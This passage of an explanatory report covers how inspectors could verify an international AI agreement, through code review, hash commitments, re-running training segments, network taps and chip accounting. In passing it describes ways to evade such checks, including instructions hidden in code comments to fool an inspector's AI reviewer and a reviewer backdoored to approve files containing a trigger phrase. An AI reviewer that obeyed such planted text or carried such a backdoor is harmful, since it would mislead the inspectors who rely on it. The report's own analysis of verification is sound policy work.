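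The company also influences what counts as one job. If it keeps a single job open for a month and feeds different programs into it, the scheduler will show only one entry. The agreement would have to define a job by the code and configuration it runs, and require a new entry whenever either changes.

### When detection deters

An inspection that catches cheating 56 times in 100 may or may not be good enough. The *system overview* answers this with the idea of a covert adversary, which it takes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A covert adversary will cheat if it can, but only if it expects to stay hidden. Inspections deter it when

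chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain.

Suppose, in invented units, that a secret project is worth 10 to a government. If the government would lose 15 by being exposed, inspectors need a chance of detection above 67 per cent to deter it. If it would lose 50, because the other side would cut off chip supplies and restart its own programme, a chance above 20 per cent is enough. Negotiators can therefore strengthen an inspection system by agreeing on heavier penalties as well as by hiring more inspectors.

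The chance of catching a company also grows over time. A company that must hide its violations loses the first time it fails, so it can't keep trying until something works, as an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can. If the company runs 20 prohibited jobs every month and inspectors check a new random sample of 4 per cent of all jobs each month, the chance of catching it within six months is over 99 per cent.

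The argument is weaker when a state could gain a great deal by cheating. A government that expected secret AI research to give it lasting military superiority might think the gain outweighed any penalty, and once it had that superiority it might not care who found out. The *system overview* also concedes that a state could build a copy of the verification system, test ways of cheating there in private and use only the ones that worked reliably. And a penalty deters a state only if it believes the other side will impose the penalty based on disputed computer logs.

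### What a reader of code can miss

These calculations all assume that inspectors can recognise a violation, which is getting harder. A large AI company's repository holds millions of lines of code, and AI systems now write much of the new code at the leading companies. The code grows faster than people can read it, and sometimes no employee can explain why a function exists, so inspectors may learn little from interviewing the engineer who approved it. The log of the agent that wrote it may be more useful. Scher and Thiergart propose that AI systems used to develop algorithms keep such logs and make them available to a trusted verifier.

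A programmer can mislead inspectors in many ways. The function that updates the weights might be called "refresh_cache". The program might load its important instructions from a data file, or assemble them while it runs, so that they don't appear in the source code. Inspectors can treat code like this as suspicious in itself, but ordinary engineering also produces a lot of messy code.

New methods are even harder to recognize, because inspectors look for what they already know. An unpublished training method may look like a pointless extra calculation or a bug. Inspectors could require the company to explain every departure from a standard training program and run a small test showing what happens without it. This would expose unexplained additions, but a company could still describe an important one as routine.

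Inspection also has a mathematical limit, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s. No general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Suppose that inspectors enforcing a ban on training had a perfect checker, which always reported correctly whether a program would ever update a model's weights. For any program P, one could write a new program that first runs P, sealed off from the model, and then updates the weights. The new program reaches its update only if P eventually stops. One could therefore use the checker to determine whether any given program eventually stops, and Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

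The theorem limits inspection less than it seems to. It concerns every possible program, but an inspector can often tell what a particular piece of ordinary code does. It also rules out only a checker that is always right. A checker that approves only code it can verify is still safe, though it will raise some false alarms.

The parties can reduce those false alarms by agreeing on a restricted format for programs. One candidate is StableHLO, an open format that describes a model's calculations as a graph of standard operations. If the agreement also limits the size of the graph and bans loops of unknown length, every permitted program must finish, and software can trace where each number goes. A rule for an inference-only cluster could then let programs read the weights but never write new ones. A cheat might still disguise altered weights as ordinary input, so inspectors would also have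 to check the data that passes between jobs. Researchers would dislike the format because many experiments use operations that nobody has standardised yet.

False alarms take up staff time. Suppose software screens all 50,000 jobs, catches 18 of the 20 prohibited ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It will produce about 518 alarms, of which only 18 are real. Staff would have to check roughly 29 alarms for every violation they found, and they might read less carefully after many false alarms.

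### Can both sides trust an AI reviewer?

The *system overview* proposes eliminating manual inspection wherever possible, partly because its design would screen millions of workloads a day. It counts each pass of data through a model as a workload, which is a far smaller unit than a job. Inspecting a whole lab also requires AI to search the lab's records. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, and it can read every configuration file instead of 4 per cent of them.

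The most relevant trial so far had mixed results. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site at OpenAI to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that there was so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability they considered significantly worse than those of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details. OpenAI was willing to let these investigators in, whereas a government might prepare files to fool a treaty inspector's AI, perhaps by hiding instructions to it in code comments.

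The two sides also have to agree on who supplies the AI reviewer. The verifier will suspect that a reviewer from the company was trained to overlook certain projects, while the company will worry that one from the verifier is collecting secrets. The *system overview* recommends that each side distrust any software that it didn't make and can't verify by formal proof. No one can give such a proof for a large neural network. Even a model whose weights both sides can download might have a hidden flaw from training that makes it approve any file containing a certain phrase.

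Each side could run its own reviewer on the same records, inside the company's building and with tight limits on what leaves the room. Human inspectors would look at every job that either reviewer flags. The company's reviewer could dispute a flag but couldn't cancel it. To measure how well the reviewers work, a joint team could plant mock violations in the records. If the verifier's reviewer finds 90 out of 100, both sides can use 90% as its estimated detection rate in the deterrence formula, at least for the kinds of violation the team thought of.

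Rehearsal is a problem here too, because the company will want to examine the verifier's AI reviewer before giving it access to code, and a government that can examine the reviewer can test disguises against it until one gets through. The verifier could respond by changing its reviewer often, or by having people read a random sample of jobs without any AI's help. Random sampling is easier to agree on, and it means that even a job disguised well enough to fool the reviewer has at least the same chance as any other of being picked for people to read.

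### How many inspectors?

No published proposal gives a firm number for the size of the inspection team, but the example cluster allows a rough estimate. The estimate assumes that an inspector spends six hours on each of the 500 largest jobs and one hour on each of the 1,500 randomly chosen ones, since many of those are near-copies of each other. It also assumes that 30 jobs a month need a deeper inquiry of 50 hours, with interviews. That adds up to 6,000 hours a month. If each inspector has 120 hours a month for actual review, after travel, meetings and reports, the company needs 50 inspectors. Staffing two posts in the machine room day and night takes another ten people. With 15 interpreters, software engineers and managers, the team comes to 75.

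Inspecting ten companies in the two countries would take 750 people in total. If AI tools cut the review hours by two-thirds, about 420 would be enough. If disguised or machine-written code tripled the hours, the inspectorate would need 1,750. The time per job is the weakest of these assumptions, because nobody has timed such reviews.

Current teams are far smaller. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, noting that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. His company has an interest in more security work, but the estimate above supports his view. The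 evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are studying particular risks, which is a smaller job than accounting for everything that runs on a cluster.

Employing 750 inspectors would cost $300 million a year, at $400,000 each including housing and security. That is about the price of the 10,000 chips in the example, if they are H100s at $30,000 each. It is also 20 times the annual budget of the main US federal agency for testing AI, which *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (Lee and Hedlin) puts at $15 million. The same paper puts the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute at almost $90 million.

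An inspectorate may find it harder to recruit qualified staff than to raise money. A note to *Article IX* cites David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget to develop a frontier model. An inspector needs less skill than that to notice that an evaluation has saved 400 checkpoints. But an inspectorate would want at least a few of those people to recognise an unpublished training method behind a misleading name, and most of them work for the companies it would be inspecting. According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, China faces a further difficulty because many of its most skilled experts work in private research institutes, which have no authority to demand access to companies' best models, let alone to read their internal logs.

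## How can inspectors tell that the code they read is the code that ran?

Even if an inspector understands every line of a training program, the company may have run a different one. Britain faced this problem earlier, when it arranged for reviewers to read the source code of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owns the centre and gives it the source code of equipment that British phone and internet companies use. The staff, 38 people at the end of 2018, need the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, chairs a board that oversees the centre's work and reports on it each year.

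Before network equipment can run source code, a program called a compiler must translate it into a binary, a file of instructions for the machine. The reviewers in Banbury read the source code, but Huawei's engineers in China had produced the binaries that British networks ran. To check that those binaries came from the code the reviewers had read, HCSEC tried to build products from the source code and compare the results with Huawei's binaries.

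The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) concluded that, eight years after the centre opened, nobody could be sure its reviewers had read the code behind the binaries in use. Huawei had supplied four products for the test. One of them, a broadband product, had a repeatable build, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks lacked. The computers that built Huawei's software contained files left over from earlier builds, some of the tools could turn the same source code into different binaries, and components with the same version number differed significantly. The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects.

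A year later, the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported that HCSEC had now matched eight product builds to their source code. But Huawei had done this as a special project instead of fixing its normal build process, and the NCSC doubted that the improvement would last. The board's *Annual Report 2021* recorded that Huawei had met the standard for eight builds in 2020 and had promised matching builds for all the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020.

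A willing company can show that its running software came from its source code, though this one needed about a decade. An AI cluster would be harder in one respect, because its engineers change their code every day and the cluster in the earlier example runs 50,000 jobs a month. But treaty inspectors could be in the data centre and collect evidence from the moment each job starts, whereas HCSEC had to work backwards from binaries that had arrived from China.

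### From source code to program

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and instructions gets the same file, bit for bit. An inspector could then build the program on a separate computer and compare it with the one on the cluster. Builds often differ for trivial reasons. A compiler may write the date into the file, for example, or combine the parts in whatever order the disk lists them.

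Much AI training code is in Python, which runs without a separate build, so inspectors can compare that part as text. But the heavy arithmetic runs in kernels, small programs that run on the chips themselves. The software often compiles these kernels when the job starts, and it may time several versions and keep the fastest. Two launches of the same source code can therefore use different kernels. Chip makers also supply some libraries only as binaries, so neither the AI company nor the inspectors can read the source.

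The company could deal with most of this by packing everything a job needs, including the finished kernels, into one file called a container image. Inspectors would check that the parts with source code build correctly, and compare the chip maker's binaries with copies from other customers. A match would show that the company hadn't altered the binaries, but not that they were harmless, and Chinese inspectors might not trust Nvidia's assurance that they were.

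### Committing before the run

A matching build shows that a program came from the source code. To stop the company from presenting a different program afterwards, inspectors need a hash commitment. A hash is a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits, that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one comma produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Before the run, the company hands over hashes of the container image, the configuration, the starting weights, the training data and its order, and the number that seeds any random choices. If inspectors later ask to see one of these files, they recompute its hash and compare it with the one they were given.

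A hash alone can reveal the contents of a small file, though. If a configuration has only 1,000 plausible versions, the verifier can hash all of them and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each file before hashing it, and revealing the number only when it shows the verifier the file. It can also combine the hashes of a million files in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one hash remains. To prove later that any one file was included, it needs to show only about 20 intermediate hashes.

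A hash of the code is stronger evidence if the company submits it before the run. A hash submitted afterward proves only that the company hasn't since changed the code it claims to have run. When the hash comes first, a company that plans to cheat must prepare a false program that will fit logs and checkpoints that don't exist yet.

When the job starts, the software that launches it should record the image's hash, the chips the job is using and the time. Each entry in this log can include the hash of the entry before it, so that inspectors who hold a recent copy of the last hash can detect whether an earlier entry has been removed. But the company controls the launching software and could make it record the hash of one program while starting another.

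Trusted execution environments, a feature of some chips such as Nvidia's H100, could help to close this gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains that they isolate a program even from the machine's owner and can give a regulator proof of what ran. The *system overview*, the 2026 draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does not rely on them, because a rival government is unlikely to trust a commercial chip maker to withstand foreign governments, let alone the company's own.

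The checkpoints are harder to fake than the launch record, because each one results from all the training before it. If the company commits to each checkpoint's hash at the time of saving, the whole series has to fit the declared program. Inspectors can test this by starting from one checkpoint and running that program on the declared data, which should produce the next checkpoint.

### Re-running part of the job

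The inspector waits until the company has filed hashes of its checkpoints, data and program, and then picks a segment of the run, perhaps steps 40,000 to 40,100. The company supplies the checkpoint from the start of the segment, the data and the program. The inspector checks all three against their hashes, runs the program, and compares the hash of the resulting weights with the one filed for the end of the segment. If they match, the program the inspector read is the one that ran during that segment.

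In 2021, computer scientists proposed "proof-of-learning" as a way to settle who had trained a disputed model. The owner would keep a record of the training run, and a judge would repeat parts of the run and compare the results with the record. Because chips rarely repeat a long calculation exactly, the judge would accept small differences. Other researchers soon showed that a forger could use this allowance to construct a false record with less work than real training. Later versions allowed smaller differences and required the trainer to commit to more details in advance.

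Even an accurate record of one training run doesn't show what the company's other chips were doing. Shavit's design addresses this by taking snapshots of the weights in the chips' memory. A snapshot that matches none of the company's training records would expose an undeclared run. But the design depends on software inside the company's own chips.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a more recent system that checks smaller pieces. It is designed for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model that they can't inspect. The system divides the model's layers into blocks, records the numbers that pass between the blocks and gives the customer hashes of those numbers. The customer can later have only a few layers and steps of their choice re-run. Treaty inspectors could use the same technique to take many small samples instead of a few large ones, although the company would have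 to record more data.

### Getting the same numbers twice

Re-running works best if the same code and data give exactly the same result each time, but on AI chips they usually don't, because of rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips split long sums among thousands of small processors, and the order of the additions can depend on which processor finishes first or how many requests the chip is handling. In training, each step builds on the last, so a tiny difference grows.

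Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, measured the effect in 2025. It gave a large model the same request 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. The main cause was that the server grouped requests into batches of varying size, which changed the order of the additions. After the company rewrote the kernels so that batch size no longer affected that order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the new kernels took 42 seconds for work that had taken 26.

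The overhead of deterministic training has since fallen. Thinking Machines now reports an overhead of about 5 per cent in its own training runs, and the Chinese company DeepSeek describes its overhead as minimal. Both companies are reporting on software that they wrote and control. Inspectors can rely on exact repeats only if everything in a job is deterministic, including the kernels, the communication between chips and the program that feeds in the data. A new version of a single library can break determinism without anybody noticing. Companies would have to keep testing for such failures, and researchers would lose some freedom to try unusual operations.

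The verifier may also want to re-run the job on a different kind of chip. A Chinese inspectorate, for example, would rather not depend on Nvidia. According to the *system overview*, the Verde system has produced identical language-model outputs on several Nvidia chip models by fixing the order of operations and using a more precise number format. A chip from another maker may round differently, and would then have to imitate the original chip's arithmetic, which is slow.

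### Tapping the cables

Everything described so far starts with records that the company's own software produced. A network tap gives the verifier a record that this software can't rewrite.

The simplest kind uses a splitter, a pair of glass fibres fused together so that some of the light in a cable goes to a second device. Both sides can inspect the splitter because it contains no electronics. The second device computes hashes of the passing data and sends only those to the verifier, while the company keeps the data. The company receives a copy of everything the device sends out and can recompute the hashes to confirm that no secrets are leaving with them.

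Suppose the company declares program A but runs program B. It can falsify its logs afterwards, but the verifier already has hashes of the data that entered and left the machines. When the verifier picks a sample, the company must supply input and output data that match those hashes, and program A must turn that input into that output. The check fails unless A and B give the same output for that input.

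Most of the parts needed to record network traffic already exist. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya notes that suppliers sell fibre splitters in volume and that the German stock exchange uses taps to record trading traffic. Such devices can handle cables carrying 800 gigabits a second. A company could still hide a message in the timing of its data packets or in their headers, where re-running the code wouldn't reveal it. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify a gateway that strips out such signals. They expect a demonstration device to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus fairly cheap parts.

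Inference is easier to tap than training. The *system overview* suggests drawing a boundary around groups of a few hundred inference chips, since little needs to cross it except requests, answers and files. For training, the verifier must either draw the boundary around the whole cluster, and see none of the traffic inside it, or also tap the much faster cables that carry the chips' corrections.

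### Whose machine does the re-running?

If the verifier supplies the computer for the re-run, it knows exactly which program it is running. Inspectors can load the files they have read and check whether they reproduce the recorded results. However, the company worries about having its program, its data and perhaps its weights on a rival's machine. A strict limit on how much data can leave the room protects the weights because they are enormous, but it may not protect a valuable training method, which might fit on a single page.

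If the company supplies the computer, its secrets stay on its own equipment. The verifier receives only hashes. It can check that some program turned the recorded input into the recorded output, and how much computation this took, but it can't tell from this whether the program was training a model or answering a question.

*Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a data centre that both sides have verified. The *system overview* gives a reason to doubt shared electronics. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build systems that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The overview proposes instead that each side use its own devices inside the company's building, with a result released only if the two sets agree. Each side would use a small, simple device that it trusts to control fast chips that it doesn't trust.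 The simple device would pass on the input but not the company's claimed answer, so a rigged chip couldn't just send that answer back.

The verifier's computer can be small. If it has 1 per cent of the cluster's computing power, and needs ten times as much processing for each computation because it has to imitate another maker's chips, it can repeat one computation in 1,000. By the sampling formula from the inspection example, the verifier then has a 10 per cent chance of catching a company that runs 100 false computations, a 63 per cent chance for 1,000, and a 95 per cent chance for 3,000.

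The harm that 1,000 false computations could do depends on their size. A 10,000-token answer from a model with 100 billion weights takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. A thousand such answers take about one three-millionth of the 6 × 10²⁴ operations in the earlier example's training run. But if one "computation" means an hour's work by the whole cluster, the run contains only 420 of them, and the verifier has a 34 per cent chance of repeating at least one. An agreement would therefore have to limit the size of each computation that the verifier samples.

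Training is awkward to check because the verifier has to start from a saved state. Suppose the example run has a million steps, each of which takes the cluster 1.5 seconds and would take the small computer about 25 minutes. If the company saves its state every 1,000 steps, the verifier can check only one segment between saves during the 17-day run. If it saves every 100 steps, the verifier can check ten. If the company used forbidden data in a tenth of the segments, the chance of detection would be 10 per cent with one check and 65 per cent with ten. The model's full state takes up about 1.4 terabytes, so saving it 10,000 times needs 14 petabytes of storage, which is a small expense compared with 10,000 chips.

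### Ruling out training without reading the program

In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026), Reuter and co-authors propose a way to learn more from re-running code on the company's own computer. They argue that inference divides naturally into small, separate pieces, while frontier training can't be divided this way. The company commits in advance to fixed weights and code. It must then show that every output of the cluster follows from those files, a limited amount of new input and a limited amount of computation. The verifier checks these limits without seeing the program.

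A very long request, of a million tokens, is about 2 megabytes of input. Training a model on a trillion tokens, far fewer than companies now use for pre-training, takes a million times as much input. If the company tried to pass off the finished weights as one output, it would exceed the input limit by a factor of a million, and the computation limit by about as much.

The company might instead divide the training into batches, each as small as an ordinary request. But each batch after the first has to start from the weights the previous batch produced, which are no longer the weights the company committed to. The company would have to bring them in as new input, along with the other numbers the training procedure keeps. For a large model, this data comes to 10 or 20 terabytes, at least five million times the limit. Engineers know ways to compress such data, but they would need to shrink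 it by that factor.

The argument is about frontier training runs. The margin is much narrower for light post-training, where all the changes to a model can sometimes fit in a file of tens of megabytes. The company will also want to replace the fixed weights whenever it releases a new model. If it could do so every hour, it could bring in a little training each time, so each replacement would need its own check. Even so, if the method works, inspectors wouldn't have to read any code on clusters used only to answer users, and could spend their time on the clusters where the agreement permits training.

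### Accounting for every chip-hour

Re-running a declared job can expose a false declaration, but it can't reveal a job the company never declared, so the verifier also needs compute accounting. Suppose the inspectors have confirmed jobs worth 6.6 million of the example cluster's 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, and the company attributes another 500,000 to crashes, repairs and idle time. Power readings can show whether the chips really were idle. The remaining 100,000 chip-hours, or 1.4 per cent of the total, are unexplained. That is far too little for the example's pre-training run, which took 4.2 million, but more than twice what the small round of post-training needed.

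A company might also hide work inside the confirmed jobs. A chip generating answers for users waits much of the time for data from memory and typically uses less than half of its arithmetic capacity, so a secret calculation could fit into the gaps. Re-running a job gives some protection because it shows how long the job should take. If a job should need 30 hours and the company recorded 50, inspectors can ask what the chips were doing for the other 20.

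A power meter alone is weak evidence that the declared code is what ran. The power a chip draws depends partly on the numbers it multiplies, so a company can claim that its declared work used numbers that take little power to process, and use the difference for something else. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates a worst-case bound on the hidden work. The bound is 1.16 when the verifier knows only the meter reading and the declared number format, and it falls to 0.059 after a series of further checks and assumptions. One of the checks is to read the numbers that the chip actually processed, which could come from the company's records or a re-run. But the lowest figure also depends on assumptions about what a cheating company is trying to do, and a verifier can't be sure of those.

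### When the results don't match

Huawei's builds failed to match their source code for years, and the NCSC blamed poor engineering. Treaty inspectors will get innocent mismatches too.

The *system overview* distinguishes three ways a check can fail. If the company can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails outright, because otherwise any cheat could blame a broken disk. Honest companies would therefore have to keep spare copies. If the data matches but the re-run gives a different result, the company may have lied about the program or its settings, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the two sides' devices disagree with each other, neither device releases a result and both sides investigate.

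Faulty chips should cause few mismatches. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it traced six interruptions in 54 days to chips that had silently produced wrong numbers. At that rate, the example cluster would have about two such errors a month, and a verifier that repeats one computation in 1,000 would almost never find one. The real rate is probably higher, because engineers don't notice every error. But even at 100 times Meta's rate, the verifier would see a mismatch in only about one month out of five. Mismatches are more likely to come from software that isn't fully deterministic, and those should show up during a trial period before the agreement takes effect.

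When a segment fails the check, the inspectors can start by repeating it, in case their own equipment made the error, and then check other segments of the same job. A chip fault would normally spoil one segment, while a company that used forbidden data probably used it in many. If a tenth of the segments are false, checking 30 more gives a 96 per cent chance of finding another. This would take more than seven weeks on the small computer in the example, so the company might have to lend the inspectors some of its own chips under supervision. If more segments fail, the inspectors move on to the launch records and the interviews.

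The verifier could abuse this procedure as well. It might have its devices report false mismatches to force the company to disclose more, or to leak secrets one bit at a time through the pattern of failures. The *system overview* therefore recommends agreeing on a maximum fault rate, above which the company may investigate the verifier's equipment. An agreement could set a similar limit for the company, so that it couldn't run an unreliable cluster for years and blame every failed check on its unreliability.

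## What would code access leave unseen?

Inspectors can read code only on clusters they know about. If a government does not declare some of its chips, it can run anything on them, and the records of its declared clusters will still be consistent. Inspectors therefore also need to know how many AI chips exist and where they are.

### Counting the chips

The count can start at the factories, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of them, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 factories produce cutting-edge AI chips. Inspectors there could record every new chip, and its owner would have to notify a registry whenever the chip moved or changed owners.

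Millions of chips left the factories before any such registry existed. Scher and Thiergart propose accounting for these chips by having each country declare its sites and the number of chips at each, and having inspectors visit and look for a random sample. If a country declares 10,000 chips at a site and 500 are missing, inspectors who look for 100 chips, chosen at random by serial number, have a 99 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing. Cameras and seals would show whether anyone removed chips between visits. AI Frontiers also proposes comparing the chip makers' production and sales records with the declared totals, and using satellite images and electricity data as an extra precaution.

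A case from Singapore illustrates what such a comparison can and can't establish. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found about 86,000 at the company's sites. That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, but the comparison doesn't show whether they are in China, in a warehouse or with another customer. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, describes a web of owners behind Megaspeed with possible ties to China. Its wider search for diverted chips covered only six months of government records, and it says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true number.

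Accurate sales records can also mislead, because they name the buyer and not the final user. American prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro ran a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026). The US agency that enforces export controls has very little money for checking where chips go after a sale, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. An agreement could fund many more checks, but a government that wanted to cheat would protect the smugglers.

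### Why not look for the buildings?

A verifier could search for hidden data centres directly. Scher and Thiergart think this may work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, but they don't trust it for smaller ones. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, and roughly 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Twenty of these 5,000-chip sites, linked by fast cables, might train a model that needs 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart expect training across separate sites to become practical, and think a determined government would accept a run that cost 30 per cent more.

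Most data centres are also irrelevant to AI training. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that more than 80 per cent of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI. Some of the irrelevant ones run classified government networks, so inspectors would have to negotiate access to buildings that probably contain no AI chips.

Another of their reasons is weaker. Each year's new chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the previous year's, so the same computing needs less power and becomes easier to hide. But this helps only a government that can get new chips, and inspectors at the factories would be there to prevent that. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also relies on tracking chips to enforce its limits on training.

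A government that linked up ordinary computers instead of using AI chips would need 5 to 10 per cent of all the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, according to an estimate from the AI Futures Project's Plan A, reported in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. No government could enlist that many in secret. The largest successful run on scattered machines so far reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips.

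### How many chips could stay hidden?

*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reports the plan's designers' estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most of these chips are in data centres too large to hide, and governments could find many of the others through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also wrote some of the plan's text, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, give a similar figure of about 99 per cent for the computing power in large data centres that governments could declare.

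The AI Futures Project gives more detail on the estimate in a supplement on covert projects. It imagines a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal, against competent American enforcement. It is 80 per cent confident that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The 1.5 per cent that Alexander reports is just above the pessimistic end of that range. The group admits that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

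In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses the computing capacity of different chips as a number of H100s. That is 0.25 per cent of the 200 million the scenario projects for the start of 2029. If the hidden stock stayed the same while the legal stock grew, the hidden share would fall to 0.1 per cent once the world had 500 million.

The numbers for today's chips are smaller but still worrying. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world total. This implies a world stock of about 22 million, and 1.5 per cent of that is 330,000.

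If 330,000 hidden H100s each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would perform 10²⁵ operations in 21 hours. They could repeat GPT-4's training in less than two days, since it took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations according to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*. By comparison, xAI trained Grok 4 in 2025 on a cluster of about 200,000 chips. The hidden chips would probably be slower than these figures suggest, because their owner would have to scatter them. At 5,000 chips a site, they would fill 66 sites and draw about 400 megawatts in total.

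A remainder of 1.5 per cent, or 330,000 H100-equivalents, would be a larger share of a single country's chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the remainder would equal a sixth of its stock. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that such estimates vary widely, and a verifier that doesn't know the total can't know what share is missing.

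The smuggling figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is detected. The median is twice the remainder that Plan A's designers expect. The comparison is a little unfair, since many smuggled chips may be in commercial data centres whose owners would declare them if Beijing told them to. But it shows how many chips can go uncounted when only one government is counting.

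### Why the remainder grows more dangerous

If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, as in the earlier example, 330,000 hidden chips could do after six years what would have taken 21 million at the start. That is nearly the world's whole stock at the end of 2025. Some chips would break, and their owner would struggle to replace them. But even if a tenth failed every year, just over half would still work after six years, and the losses would set the project back by less than a year.

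The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better ones. That leaves time for a deal to work, but the result depends heavily on how fast methods improve. If each halving took two years instead of one, the six years in the example would become twelve. Plan A would therefore hold back research on algorithms and let the legal stock of chips grow, so that the hidden project falls further behind. However, if the agreement collapsed, a government could switch a huge stock of legal chips to forbidden research.

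The hidden project could also use what other laboratories publish, which would be nearly everything under Plan A's transparency rule. One reader of *AI 2040* proposed instead restricting advanced AI research to people with security clearances, with Chinese and American officials present in each other's laboratories. Another replied that both governments would still learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run it in secret. The same objection applies to code access, because an inspector who learns of a breakthrough at a declared site can report it to a government with undeclared chips.

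### Ideas and small experiments

Some research needs hardly any chips. A researcher can work out a new training method on paper and test it on a few chips in an office, and no large cluster will have a record of either. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is an example. Google's researchers trained the larger model in their 2017 paper on one machine with eight chips in three and a half days. The run took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single H100 could now perform in about 16 hours.

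Small runs can also produce usable models. The small round of post-training in the earlier example took 42,000 chip-hours, so 100 hidden chips would finish it in under 18 days. The company would need an already trained model to start from, but it might be able to use one that anybody can download.

Methods that work in small experiments often fail in large models, so a company that wants to profit from a new idea will usually have to test it on more chips. Inspectors will see none of this testing if the company does it on a hidden cluster. If it uses a declared cluster, they may see that the method was already finished when it was added to the repository, with no earlier failed attempts, and can ask where the earlier work took place.

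### What people might reveal

A hidden project needs engineers, electricians and guards, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as separate layers of verification that could provide some assurance with little preparation, but they say it is unclear how effective any of them would be. The effectiveness of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are.

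Suppose 500 people know about a project, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it in any year. The chance that at least one reports it within five years is 92 per cent. If fear of prison or of harm to their families cuts each person's chance to one in 20,000, the figure falls to 12 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a whistleblowing programme that works well in California might fail in a state that treats disclosure as treason, where an offer of asylum is useful only to people who can get out of the country.

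The Soviet Union kept a much larger secret. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, it expanded a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected it, but they learned how big the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The convention provided for no inspections, so the Soviet authorities faced less scrutiny than a government would under an AI agreement with inspectors on site.

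Interviews have a different weakness because inspectors mostly meet the staff of declared sites, who may know nothing about the hidden project. But they may know that several of their best colleagues left and that nobody will say where they went. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Scher and Thiergart think tracking relevant researchers could be promising, but they worry about privacy and national sovereignty.

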